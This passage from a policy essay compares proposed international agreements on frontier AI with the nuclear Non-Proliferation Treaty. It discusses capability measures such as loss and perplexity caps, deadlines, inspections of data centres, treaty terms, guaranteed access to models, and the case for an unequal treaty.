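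Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief gives an example from his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability, but a limit on loss would have treated them as equals because both have a loss of about 0.904.

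Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that capability among open-weight models with the same perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. An American promise to respect such a cap would then look weak to a country that had agreed not to build frontier AI at all.

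The scores are not yet comparable either. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a score of 0.70 at OpenAI means something different from 0.70 at Anthropic. A treaty would need one test for everyone, and inspectors would have to keep it secret so that developers could not train on it.

A bargain would probably need both a limit on computation, which inspectors can check before training starts, and tests of the finished model for dangerous abilities. For the bargain to be fair, the tests would have to treat every developer alike. If an American model and a Brazilian model failed the same test, both models would have to stay closed, or both developers would have to stop.

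### Dates in place of good faith

Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, so the five nuclear-weapon states can always say they are trying. Scher and colleagues propose deadlines that would bind the United States like every other member. Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it into a facility open to inspectors. Each would then have to update its declaration at least every 90 days. A group of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the banned amount of training.

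OpenAI's proposal is closer to Article VI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Companies would at least have to demonstrate their safeguards, so Downes (2026) is too harsh in arguing, in a short commentary called *People must remain in control of the future*, that the proposal amounts to having no limits. OpenAI also says it paused training of its most capable models in September, to its competitive disadvantage. But nobody can accuse a company of crossing the limit until the proposal gives a number for it.

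Precise duties also need penalties. Several of the thirteen steps of 2000 were specific, and they lapsed because nobody could penalise the governments that abandoned them. An AI agreement could attach a consequence to each deadline. For example, Washington might promise to pass a law within a year that binds its companies. If Congress did not act, other members' duty not to train frontier models would be suspended until it did.

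One objection is that this would punish everyone. If frontier AI is dangerous, other countries do not want more of it, and Washington would know they were reluctant to use their right. A financial penalty would be more credible. The United States could deposit money or computing time with the agency in advance, and the other members would receive it if Washington missed a deadline. But a president cannot promise what Congress will do, and a treaty with penalties would be harder to get through the Senate, where it needs two-thirds of the votes.

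### Inspectors in the leader's laboratories

Unlike the nuclear treaty, the MIRI draft would make the most powerful members accept inspection too. Inspectors would monitor large groups of chips in every member country. China and the United States would have inspectors working in each other's data centres. Before a medium-sized training run, inspectors could read the code and data, but they could not take any storage devices away.

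The United States has accepted Russian inspectors before. The 1987 missile treaty allowed each side to watch the gates of a factory where the other had made missiles. For up to 13 years, inspectors could weigh the larger vehicles that came out and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factory. An inspector who stayed outside an AI data centre could measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think these measurements would give some clues, but inspectors would probably need more to be confident that nobody was training a banned model.

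Inspectors inside AI companies could learn commercial and military secrets. Even publishing perplexity scores gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", as Pachocki wrote (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A Chinese inspector who read OpenAI's training code would learn far more, and inspections could shrink the American lead faster than the agreement slowed China. The agreement could reduce this risk by using inspectors from countries without frontier developers and having them report only whether a company had kept to the limit.

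Military data centres are harder to deal with. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues admit that this could hurt the agreement if others saw it as unfair. Lighter checks could also make the agreement less effective, since a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would naturally do it in a military facility.

According to The Rupture Brief, American companies have started to accept independent evaluators, whom Kaplan also favours. This makes inspection more practical, but it would not settle the complaint about inequality, because a foreign government that had to admit international inspectors would want them in American laboratories too.

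### A fixed term

When the non-nuclear states agreed to a permanent treaty in 1995, they lost most of their leverage over the five nuclear states. The MIRI draft would give other members even less. It has no end date, and leaving would require 12 months' notice, compared with three in the nuclear treaty. A country would also have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips before it left. The remaining members could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

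Scher and colleagues would make leaving an AI agreement difficult because one departure could restart the race. The same risk is the main objection to a fixed term. New START had a fixed term, and nothing replaced it when it ran out. An expiry date would also encourage companies to stockpile chips and prepare to resume training the day after the agreement ended. The United States would probably gain most from that because it has the most computing power.

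A fixed term may not give weaker members much leverage. States that feared frontier AI would need the agreement, as non-nuclear states needed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, so they could hardly threaten to let it lapse.

The leading countries' privileges could expire while the rest of the agreement stays in force. Inspections and limits on training would continue, but the American and Chinese vetoes on the council would end after five years unless a majority of the other members voted to renew them. Those members could then refuse to renew them without restarting a race. The United States might object that it would never have signed without a permanent veto, and the other members would have to decide how much to believe that.

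### Access that Washington cannot withdraw at will

Article IV gave non-nuclear states no guarantee of supply, and the June cut-off showed that foreign users of American AI have none either. In the worked example, a reliable guarantee would have been worth 10 to a country that feared such cut-offs, half of what the country lost by giving up its own frontier models.

Existing drafts offer little access to frontier models. Members of the MIRI agreement could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, but they would have no right to use models trained by others. *Keep the Future Human* offers members technical support and would use export controls to keep advanced hardware from countries that stayed out. Both plans encourage countries to join largely by making it worse to stay out. Governments may sign for that reason, but it will not convince them that the terms are fair.

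Other researchers have proposed sharing the benefits of AI more directly. In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In 2024 O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", a club of countries that would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits with others and use hardware controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. These schemes could give poorer countries more than Article IV did. But a windfall may never come, and a country that receives a share of the profits still does not control its own access to the technology.

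A stronger guarantee could imitate the IAEA's fuel bank, which exists to help countries whose suppliers have cut them off. A developer would deposit a copy of its closed model with an operator in a neutral country, who would keep serving members if Washington or the developer cut off their access. The main risk is theft, since each copy gives thieves another target. A developer that discovered a serious flaw would also need a quick way to have the copy switched off.

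A simpler rule might provide most of the benefit. The United States could cut off a member's access only for reasons listed in the agreement, such as proven misuse or a dangerous flaw in the model, and an independent panel would review the decision within days. If the reason was a flaw, American users would lose access too. The June order would have broken this rule because it singled out users by nationality. The United States would lose a means of pressure, but its promise of access would be worth more to the countries it is trying to persuade.

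### The case for an unequal treaty

Equal terms could leave the leading country less safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". If the United States and China agreed to stop at the same threshold and China secretly continued, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. This happened with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons for everyone but included no inspections. The Soviet Union had helped to write it, yet built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

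Equal terms were also unusually easy to accept in the chemical case, because the United States hardly wanted the weapons it gave up. In 1985, years before the convention opened for signature, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical stockpile, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The treaty banning nuclear weapons also sets an equal rule, but nuclear-armed states want to keep their weapons, and none has joined. In this respect frontier AI is much more like nuclear weapons than chemical ones, since the American government regards leadership in AI as vital.

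An unequal treaty that most states join can therefore do more good than an equal one that the leader rejects. Suppose an equal AI treaty would be worth 100 to the world and an unequal one 60, and the United States has an even chance of accepting the unequal one. Insisting on equality is then better only if the United States has more than a 30 per cent chance of accepting the equal one. These numbers are invented, but present American policy suggests the chance is well below 30 per cent for a treaty that stops American companies.

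This argument is strongest against a common limit on training and weaker against the other terms. The United States could accept dates, restrictions on cutting off members and a common threshold for publishing weights while keeping its most advanced models. None of these terms would require foreign inspectors to read American training code. The basic inequality would remain, but governments would have fewer broken promises to complain about later.

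Negotiators might also start with unequal terms and promise equal ones later. Article VI of the NPT was a promise of this kind, but the inequality remains more than fifty years later. An AI agreement could make the promise more convincing by having the equal terms take effect automatically on a fixed date, unless the members that had given up frontier AI voted to postpone them.
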